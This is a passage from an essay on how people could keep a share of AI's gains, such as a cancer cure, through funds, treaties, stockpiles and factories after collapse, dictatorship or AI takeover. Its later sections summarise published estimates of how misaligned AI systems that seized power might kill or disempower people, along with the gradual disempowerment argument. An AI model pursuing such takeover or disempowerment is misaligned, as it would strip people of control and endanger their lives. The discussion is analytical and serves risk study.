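The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* explains that, unlike an American private foundation, such a company doesn't have to distribute 5% of its assets each year and can disclose less. It also has more freedom to pay individuals directly, which could be useful if charities stopped working after a disaster. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor, said the announcement was more an intention to do something later than an action now.

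The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has more wealth. It made about $41 million in grants in 2025, or $1 for every $4,000 it held at the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A 5% payout would have been more than $8 billion, though shares in a private company are hard to sell. The foundation has since promised larger sums, including $250 million to help workers and economies cope with AI (Next Wave Wire, *OpenAI’s $250 Million Jobs Push Arrives*, 2026).

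OpenAI's nonprofit once had a stronger claim to extreme profits. Market Memo's *Breaking Down Anthropic's Ownership* describes a cap that limited early investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. If a $10 million investment had grown to $50 billion, the investor would have kept $1 billion and the nonprofit would have received $49 billion. The cap would have been worth most in a future with transformative AI, but OpenAI dropped it in October 2025. The nonprofit now benefits from the company's success only in proportion to its stake.

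A promise that may not be paid for decades also has to outlast the people who made it. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's filing says that once most of the founders have left, directors would serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a takeover. Directors would have to follow the company's public-benefit purpose even if an outsider obtained the special shares that elect most of the board. These rules give the mission some protection, but they don't oblige a future board to pay anyone a particular sum.

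### Agreements between countries

Some proposals would give a share of AI's benefits to countries that have no leading AI company. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes benefit sharing as a way to persuade such countries to join a safety treaty, for example by giving them AI technology or the resources to use it. It cites a 2025 report by Claire Dennis and others suggesting that leading countries might agree to share because they would gain new customers. The paper also describes a certification scheme whose members would restrict trade in AI products with countries outside it. Such a scheme could work without a world court, but only while the leading country still needed other countries' markets.

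The WHO Pandemic Agreement goes further than these proposals, because its main text has already been adopted. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, manufacturers that take part would aim to make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO during a pandemic emergency, at least half of that free and the rest at affordable prices. If they made two billion doses of a vaccine, WHO would have 400 million to distribute, at least 200 million of them free.

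The agreement doesn't yet bind anyone. The World Health Assembly adopted it in May 2025, but Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* reports that countries can't sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits. They didn't finish it by May 2026. In November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target. Sixty countries will then have to ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

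One of the main disputes is over enforcement. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that rich countries want to let companies use genetic sequences anonymously, without signing an enforceable contract. WHO would then struggle to show which companies owed anything. Ramakrishnan (2026) adds in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that countries still disagree about which pathogens to cover, including whether to leave out influenza.

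The theory of early agreement helps explain why the talks are difficult. Nobody knows where the next pandemic will begin, so every country has some reason to want insurance. But the countries with the big vaccine manufacturers are already known, and they have less to gain from a promise to share because they expect to be among the first to get vaccines.

Even a finished agreement would cover only pandemics. It might help after an attack with an engineered virus, but it would give nobody a claim to the cancer cure.

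### If the company, the money or the court is gone

A promise from one company is worth little if another company wins. Anthropic's fund holds Anthropic shares, and the OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI, so either could lose nearly everything if its company failed. A public fund that owned 5% of each of five companies would own 5% of the winner, whichever of the five it was. It would still get nothing if a sixth company won, or if a government built the winning system in secret.

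Inflation destroys the value of a promised fixed sum but does much less harm to a promised share. Under the Windfall Clause, a company that stayed rich while the world became poor would even owe more. Suppose a catastrophe cuts world output by 80% from the $268 trillion in the example, and a company still makes $1 trillion in profit. It would have owed $7.3 billion before the catastrophe, but its profit is now 1.9% of world output, so it owes about $98 billion. If the currency has collapsed, though, even that payment may not buy any medicine.

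Contracts also depend on courts that can enforce them, and a company with a superintelligence might be able to ignore a court. Bostrom and colleagues warn that it is hard to hedge against upheaval when people break contracts and violate property rights on a large scale. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests using smart contracts, programs that make payments automatically, to send part of the royalties from publicly funded discoveries back to public computing centres. This helps only a little, because a program that can make payments without a judge while the payment network is running still can't make a company report its sales honestly or hand over medicine.

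A government could also seize the asset. Foreign beneficiaries would probably lose first, as other countries did when India held back vaccines during COVID-19. A national wealth fund would be especially easy to seize because the government might already control it. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises the separate problem of a government owning part of a company it has to regulate. Officials might hesitate to block a dangerous product if that would shrink everyone's dividend. Keeping the assets in several countries would limit what any one government could take, though it wouldn't help much if they all seized their part in the same emergency.

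Some beneficiaries will die before the gains arrive. In the basic example, 77 of the 1,000 people die of ordinary causes in ten years. If their claims pass to their heirs, somebody has to find the heirs, which could be impossible after a catastrophe that destroyed records. If their claims lapse, each of the 923 people still alive gets about 8% more. Letting claims lapse is simpler and sends the money to people who can still use the treatment, but it would be unfair to a child who had depended on a dead parent, unless the child had a claim too.

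Neither rule helps the person who died. Only paying something early can do that, as compensating people for risk would suggest. If a fund pays out 4% of its value each year from the start, someone who dies near the end of year 9 will have received nine payments. After ten years the fund will be about a third smaller than if it had saved everything. That is a large loss if the money will later buy cures, but a reasonable one for people who are unlikely to live to see them.

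### Claims to doses, computing power and access

After a catastrophe, a sick person needs the medicine itself more than the money to pay for it. A claim in kind avoids the problem of a worthless currency, but it depends on other things:

| Claim | What the holder also needs | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A share of the doses a factory makes | Transport and clinics | The factory stops or a government blocks exports |
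| A licence and instructions for making the drug | A factory, ingredients and trained staff | Nobody has practised making it |
| Computers in the holder's own country | Electricity, spare parts and engineers | The chips become obsolete |
| Access to an AI model over the internet | A connection and a willing provider | The provider cuts off access |
| A local copy of an AI model | Suitable computers | Someone steals the copy or uses it to build weapons |

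A poor country can't stockpile a cure that doesn't exist yet, but it could secure a licence in advance and build a factory that makes existing drugs in the meantime. Companies sometimes grant such licences early. Gilead, for example, licensed lenacapavir to generic manufacturers before the FDA approved it for preventing HIV. For the cancer cure, a licence and a working local factory would probably be worth more than a promise of doses from abroad, because the country could keep using both after trade stopped. A treatment that needs a separate batch for each patient would be much harder to copy.

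A claim to computing power should be for a share rather than a fixed amount. In Gan's model, a leading laboratory's computing power quadruples every year. If a country's fixed amount starts at 1% of the laboratory's total, it will be about 0.001% after five years. That might be enough to run an old medical model, but it wouldn't be enough to keep up with new research.

*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends public computing centres with an explicit duty to serve developing countries, and development banks that help pay for access. It also calls for software that users can move between centres, which would help if a war or a government closed one. A country that relies on a centre abroad still has a weaker claim than one with its own machines. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* would add a condition that discoveries of public interest be affordable if they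 were made with public computers or data. For patients, that would be closer to what they need than a share of the royalties.

### How a failing claim shows itself early

Beneficiaries can find out whether a promise is reliable before an enormous windfall arrives. O'Keefe and colleagues include the 1% bracket partly as a test. In their example economy, a company with profits equal to 0.2% of world product would owe about $2.7 billion. A company that hid its profits to avoid that bill would be unlikely to pay $488 billion later.

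Small payments from a large fund can also be a warning sign. A new fund needs time to find good projects, so the OpenAI Foundation's low spending in 2025 is only weak evidence of a problem. But if a fund is still distributing a tiny fraction of its wealth after five years, and hasn't said what would make it distribute more, people should stop counting on it. A change of terms is a worse sign. OpenAI removed its profit cap while the largest payments were still hypothetical and few people had a strong reason to defend them.

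Missed deadlines are harder to interpret. Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reports concern that delay could endanger the Pandemic Agreement. But some delegations told the Third World Network, which published Ramakrishnan's report, that they saw no reason to rush when the stakes were so high. They may be right, since a late annex with enforceable contracts would be worth more to poor countries than an earlier one without them.

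The most direct way to test a claim in kind is to use it. A country with a right to doses could ask for a small shipment of an existing drug each year, and a country with a right to computing power could run its own work on the promised machines for a week. If customs holds the shipment for three months in an ordinary year, the country should arrange another source before it needs one.

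## Delivering the gains after a collapse or a loss of human control

A country that has arranged a second source of medicine still needs a supplier able and willing to provide it. A survivable catastrophe could remove the ability or the willingness. After a collapse, survivors may be free to share a cure but no longer able to manufacture it. If a small group or an AI system has taken control, the factories may still work, but whoever controls them decides who gets treated.

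### What people could store

An AI-designed treatment needs far more than AI, and some of what it needs keeps much better than the rest:

| What the treatment needs | Can people store it? | Likely weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Formula and manufacturing instructions | Yes, on paper | Finding people who can follow them |
| The AI model | Yes, on ordinary drives | Chips to run it |
| Chips | For some years | Nobody can make new ones without very specialised factories |
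| Electricity | Fuel for months, solar panels for decades | Batteries and spare parts |
| Laboratory and factory equipment | Yes, with maintenance | Filters, seals and pure chemicals |
| Finished doses | Often years for pills, usually less for biological drugs | Expiry and refrigeration |
| Supply chains | No, only some of the goods they carry | Ingredients from abroad |
| Trained staff | No | Each generation has to teach the next |

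The AI is one of the easier things to save. A model with a trillion weights (the numbers it learned in training), stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. Running it would take roughly eight top-end chips and 10 kilowatts, about as much power as four electric kettles. If 5% of the working chips failed each year, eight spares would last about 20 years.

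Survivors could therefore still have the AI that designed the cancer cure long after losing the means to make the cure. The AI could train technicians or suggest a substitute for an ingredient they could no longer get, but someone would still have to make the substitute.

### A formula with a tenth of the factories

Suppose that each year 1,000 people in one region develop the cancer and a local factory makes 1,250 courses of the cure. A catastrophe kills one person in five, so about 800 people a year now need treatment. The formula survives, but output falls by 90% to 125 courses a year, enough for about 16% of those patients.

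If engineers then double output every three years, supply catches up with need after about eight years. Some 6,400 people fall ill in that time. How many of them go without depends on what the region prepared:

| Preparation | People who go without over the eight years |
|---|---|
| None, and the formula is lost | At least 6,400 |
| Stored formula | 3,500 |
| Stored formula and 1,000 stockpiled courses | 2,500 |
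| Stored formula and a second small factory, which doubles the output that survives | 1,650 |

The stockpile helps immediately but runs out after about 18 months. The second factory helps more overall because it gives engineers twice as much to build on. If each doubling took six years instead of three, the second factory would save about 3,700 people from going without, while the stockpile would still save only 1,000.

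The fall in output may also have a single cause. If the factory has half its electricity and 40% of its staff, but only a tenth of one essential ingredient, adding generators won't increase the number of courses it can make. Planners need to identify that ingredient before the catastrophe, while they can still find a second supplier.

### Whether industry would come back

All of this assumes that some industry survives. Luisa Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, considers what would happen if it didn't. By collapse, Rodriguez means that nearly all the world's industrial farming, water, power, transport, communications and government stop working for more than six months. She judges three cases:

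| Share of people killed | Other damage | Survivors | Extinction within about a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 4 billion | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | Ruined infrastructure, severe climate change | 800 million | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | Ruined infrastructure, temporary climate change | 800,000 | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. Still, her analysis suggests that as few as 300 people could restore the population, according to *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021).

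Part of the reason is leftover supplies, which she thinks would keep survivors of the mildest case alive for one to ten years while they learned to farm. Between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers and already know how. The other part is that many separate groups are unlikely to all die out, even if each one probably will. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that they all die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. If the same people live in 80 groups of 100,000, that chance is 45%.

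This arithmetic treats each group's fate as independent, as Rodriguez acknowledges. If there were a 5% chance of a lingering pathogen reaching and killing every group, the risk of extinction would be at least 5% no matter how many groups there were. Her view of life without food, water and power systems is also based on only five to ten hours of research, using popular books, newspaper articles and experts. She gives a good counterexample in the Franklin expedition, whose more than 100 men died in the Arctic, where the Inuit lived well, because the men didn't know how to hunt there.

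Even if Rodriguez is right, the survival of the species does little for someone with cancer. Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, estimates that going from hunting and gathering to modern industry takes about 5,000 years under good conditions. Half of that is the step from early farming to a complex pre-industrial state, based on historical records of 23 regions. The last step, to industry, takes about 500 years, judging by how slowly workers left farming in the countries that industrialised first.

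China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in only 50 years by borrowing technology from countries that already had it. Jehn expects survivors of a collapse to make this shift more slowly because no industrial country would be left to borrow from. Stored manuals and a working AI model might replace some of the teaching, but survivors could not buy machines from abroad as China could.

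For patients, the most important question is whether any industrial region keeps going. Most of the experts Rodriguez spoke to thought some would, even if half of humanity died, as long as roads, power lines and the climate were undamaged. But one told her that some resilience specialists expect the economy to collapse once 40% of people are dead or not working. A catastrophe that killed 20% of people could reach that level if another 20% were ill, caring for relatives or afraid to leave home. *Resilience*, a page of research notes, includes a study by King of places likely to keep some of their complexity, with New Zealand and Iceland on its shortlist. A drug factory in such a place would be a sensible investment, but someone would have to build it before the catastrophe.

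The philosopher William MacAskill is more hopeful about rebuilding. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he argues that if 99% of people died, the remaining 80 million would still have machines to copy, libraries to read and probably some engineers and chemists. Hiroshima had a limited rail service within days of the atomic bomb and regained its population in about a decade. This is weak evidence about recovery from a global collapse, because the rest of Japan could send help. MacAskill also worries that survivors would lack easily mined coal. His optimism isn't independent of Rodriguez's, since he advised her on the project.

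MacAskill puts the chance of a breakdown in international coordination at about one in three, and the chance of a long stagnation in technology at the same figure. Schliesser (2022), in *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1*, objects that MacAskill treats such risks as separate when a great war could increase many of them at once. The chance of both happening would be about 11% if the two risks were independent, but about 33% if they always occurred together. A region facing only one of them may still be able to replace a missing drug, by importing it or inventing a substitute, but a region that can do neither has no way to replace it.

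Others doubt that recovery would happen. *From Regions to the World* argues that a general crisis has become less likely but would be far more severe, and that recovery from a systemic collapse would be unlikely. Haydn Belfield, who wrote a 2023 book chapter on the subject, considers both extinction and permanent collapse unlikely but can't rule them out. Used-up resources are a common worry. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* argues that each rebuilding would be harder than the last once the easily accessible resources were gone, though Jehn notes that ruins would contain a lot of refined metal.

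Some of the disagreement comes from the word "recovery", which writers on the subject rarely define. A commenter on *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, another of Rodriguez's posts, takes it to mean regaining roughly the technology of 1945. By that definition, a civilisation that could make penicillin but not most modern cancer drugs could count as recovered.

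### When a small group controls the cure

Belfield thinks the kind of politics that would dominate a rebuilt world is a more important question than whether survivors rebuild. The same question arises if a few people seize power without any collapse, perhaps during the emergency after an attack. A participant in the discussion *Irrecoverable collapse* pointed out that a worldwide dictatorship would need advanced technology and a highly organised society. Such a government would therefore probably have the cure and working factories.

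Rulers have usually needed other people to grow food, pay taxes, fight and keep order, which gave those people some bargaining power. If workers produce 60% of output, a general strike costs rulers most of their income, but if machines produce 95%, it costs them only 5%. AI police and soldiers would remove another check on rulers, because they might carry out orders that a human army would refuse.

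Countries that live off minerals offer a partial precedent. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an essay discussed below, one participant notes that the rulers of such countries need very few citizens. Another replies that these rulers still need customers abroad and face sanctions if they kill many people. Those reasons for restraint would apply to a group that controlled AI in a single country, but not to one that controlled it everywhere.

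The group might still share, because sharing would be cheap. The generic version of lenacapavir costs about $40 a year. At that price, a drug for all eight billion people would cost $320 billion a year, or about 0.3% of what the world produces now. Some members of the group might feel an obligation to everyone else, or have friends and relatives outside it. Members would also have selfish reasons to treat infections, since a disease that spreads among the poor can infect the group too.

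Safety testing gives dictators another selfish reason to share an anti-ageing drug. Rare harms may appear only after hundreds of thousands of people have taken a drug, so a dictator who plans to take one for centuries would want many others to take it first. Patients might get early access, but to the least tested doses, and perhaps without the right to refuse.

Low cost doesn't guarantee sharing, however. Mbeki's government restricted nevirapine even though it faced elections and could have had the drug free. Rulers might also use medicine as a threat. If people need a new dose every year, a ruler can punish critics by ending their treatment, without imprisoning them. People living under past dictatorships could hope for a better successor when the dictator died, but a ruler who has stopped ageing could stay in power for centuries. Such rulers seem most likely to share vaccines and least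 likely to share treatments that keep potential rivals alive.

### When AI systems are in control

An AI system in control would need even less from people than a dictator would, and it couldn't catch their diseases. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power, about half the people alive would die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction.

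Greenblatt considers three causes of death. The AIs might expand their industry until people couldn't live on Earth, for example by boiling the oceans, which he gives a 15% chance of causing extinction. They might want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, which adds about 4 percentage points. They might also kill to win or keep power, which he gives a 5% chance of causing extinction if industrial expansion hasn't already done so. The total chance of extinction is a little under 25%, which he rounds up to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die, so the average share who die is 25% + 0.75 × 35%, or about 51%.

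Greenblatt thinks survival is this likely because sparing people would take so little of an AI's time and resources. It would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. An AI might accept that if it cared about people even slightly, or if it expected to meet other civilisations willing to reward it. A comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* gives a similar estimate of what sparing people would take, and puts the chance that a takeover kills billions nearer to 50% than 99%.

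Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* argues that a superintelligence wouldn't leave Earth its sunlight just because it would lose little by doing so. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77.18, and he wouldn't give a stranger that much just because he could afford it.

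The dispute is about whether AIs would care about people at all, and in what way, because Greenblatt doesn't claim that AIs would spare people just because doing so takes few resources. One critic points out that a billionth of the reachable universe could be a whole galaxy, and an AI that mildly preferred people to survive might still prefer the galaxy. Greenblatt replies that some kinds of caring don't work like that, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. In the later comments, though, he raises his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills most people, or does something equally bad to them, from about 25% to perhaps 35%.

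Nate Soares thinks an AI's weak preference about humans would probably become distorted, so that something other than ordinary living people would best satisfy it. He adds that if an AI kept only copies of people to sell to aliens, most of us would call that death. At best, he expects humanity to end up as something like zoo animals. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page accompanying their book, he and Yudkowsky compare such possibilities to a miracle cure after drinking poison. A slim chance of survival could be a reason to prepare for survivors if the preparation were cheap, though they are right that it is no reason to build the AI.

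Greenblatt's average is a poor guide for such preparation. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects a superintelligence to kill either hardly anyone or nearly everyone, and gives only an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people. He compares this with fatal airliner accidents, about half of which kill everybody on board. The comparison is imperfect, because an AI might use a pathogen as a weapon, and the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans. But if Levin is roughly right, a plan that assumes half of people survive prepares for a future that probably won't happen.

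Most of this debate is about whether people would survive, but survivors would still fall ill. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that an AI with even weak concern for humanity could help people flourish while giving up little, because the necessary infrastructure would need only part of whatever resources it allotted them. On this view, patients might get excellent medical care without having any say over their future.

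However, an AI could care about people without giving them medicine. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* cites Paul Christiano's argument that AI might be somewhat nice to people, as people are to animals. We protect wild elephants without treating their cancers. Zoos do provide veterinary care, but they also decide where the animals live and whether they breed.

A billionth could also be far too little at first. Today's economy produces a little over $100 trillion a year. If an AI ran an economy 1,000 times that size, a billionth of its output would be about $100 million a year, or little more than one cent per person. Greenblatt's billionth is a share of everything the AI could eventually reach in space, so in the long run it is enormous. But someone who develops cancer in the first decade needs help while the economy is still much smaller, so the share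 would have to be much larger then.

### Losing a share without a takeover

Control could also pass to AI slowly, a possibility raised in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026). *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), gives the fullest version of the argument. They think economies, governments and cultures serve us reasonably well partly because they can't run without people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, companies and governments have less reason to serve people.

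The changes reinforce one another. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has more reason to please those companies than to please its citizens. The companies can use their wealth to shape laws, and AI-made media can persuade voters to accept the result. Anyone who refuses to use AI falls behind competitors who use it. People can lose control in this way without any system being hostile or seizing power, and without anyone deciding that they should.

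People could receive a much smaller share of all income and still be richer than before if the economy grew enough. If their share fell from 100% to 5% while the economy grew a hundredfold, their average income would be five times as high. If the economy grew only tenfold, their average income would halve. Even in the richer case, AI systems might outbid people for land and electricity, and people might lack the power to defend their 5%.

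Health care would probably suffer in ways that patients found hard to trace. Governments and employers now have a financial reason to keep people well, because sick people can't work, and drug companies develop treatments for buyers who can pay. If people earned and produced little, both incentives would weaken, and a cure might never be funded even if it were technically easy.

Retired people don't work, but many receive expensive care because they vote, own property and have relatives who care about them, so rights can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But retired people live in countries that still depend on other people's labour, so their position doesn't show that the same rights would last if nobody's labour mattered. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has shared its oil wealth widely, while many countries with weaker institutions have not. That suggests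 securing people's share of the gains from AI before their labour stops mattering rather than afterwards.

### Preparations that help in more than one aftermath

Some preparations work only if the survivors remain free, while others could help under a hostile ruler too:

| Preparation | After a collapse | Under a small group | Under AI control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating people before the catastrophe | Helps | Helps | Helps |
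| Factories and trained staff in several countries | Helps a great deal | Helps until the group seizes them | Probably little |
| Published instructions for making the drug | Helps if a factory remains | Makes secret production easier | Probably little |
| Stockpiled doses | Helps for a short time | Helps if people can hide them | Probably little |
| Local copies of medical AI models | Helps while chips last | Helps if the group can't disable them | Probably little |

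Treating people early is the most reliable preparation because nobody can easily confiscate a treatment that has already worked. The risk of catastrophe also makes a single-dose cure much more valuable than a daily pill, so a health service worried about that risk should pay extra for the cure even if both work equally well in normal times. Shortening the delivery lag helps people even if the catastrophe never comes, which makes it easier to justify than a bunker.

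Simple drugs come next. A pill that many ordinary factories can make is more likely to remain available after a collapse, and harder for a ruler to monopolise, than a treatment that needs a separate batch for each patient. Developers could ask AI to look for simpler versions of complex treatments while supply chains still work. They should also have technicians practise making them, since written instructions usually leave out some of what experienced staff know.

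Stored knowledge can help survivors of a collapse only if they can reach it. The Arch Mission Foundation has an archive intended for the Moon, where it would be safe from nearly anything that happened on Earth, but survivors could not get to it without spaceflight. Paper copies in hospitals and universities, in the languages that local staff read, would be far more useful, though less durable.

Someone could use a local copy of an AI model to make a pathogen. A narrow medical model, or tested instructions for a few hundred essential drugs, would provide much of the benefit with less risk.

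None of these measures, including stockpiles and spare factories, would protect patients for long from a group or an AI that could find every factory and had decided to close them. People therefore also need to limit how much power any company, government or AI system can gain.
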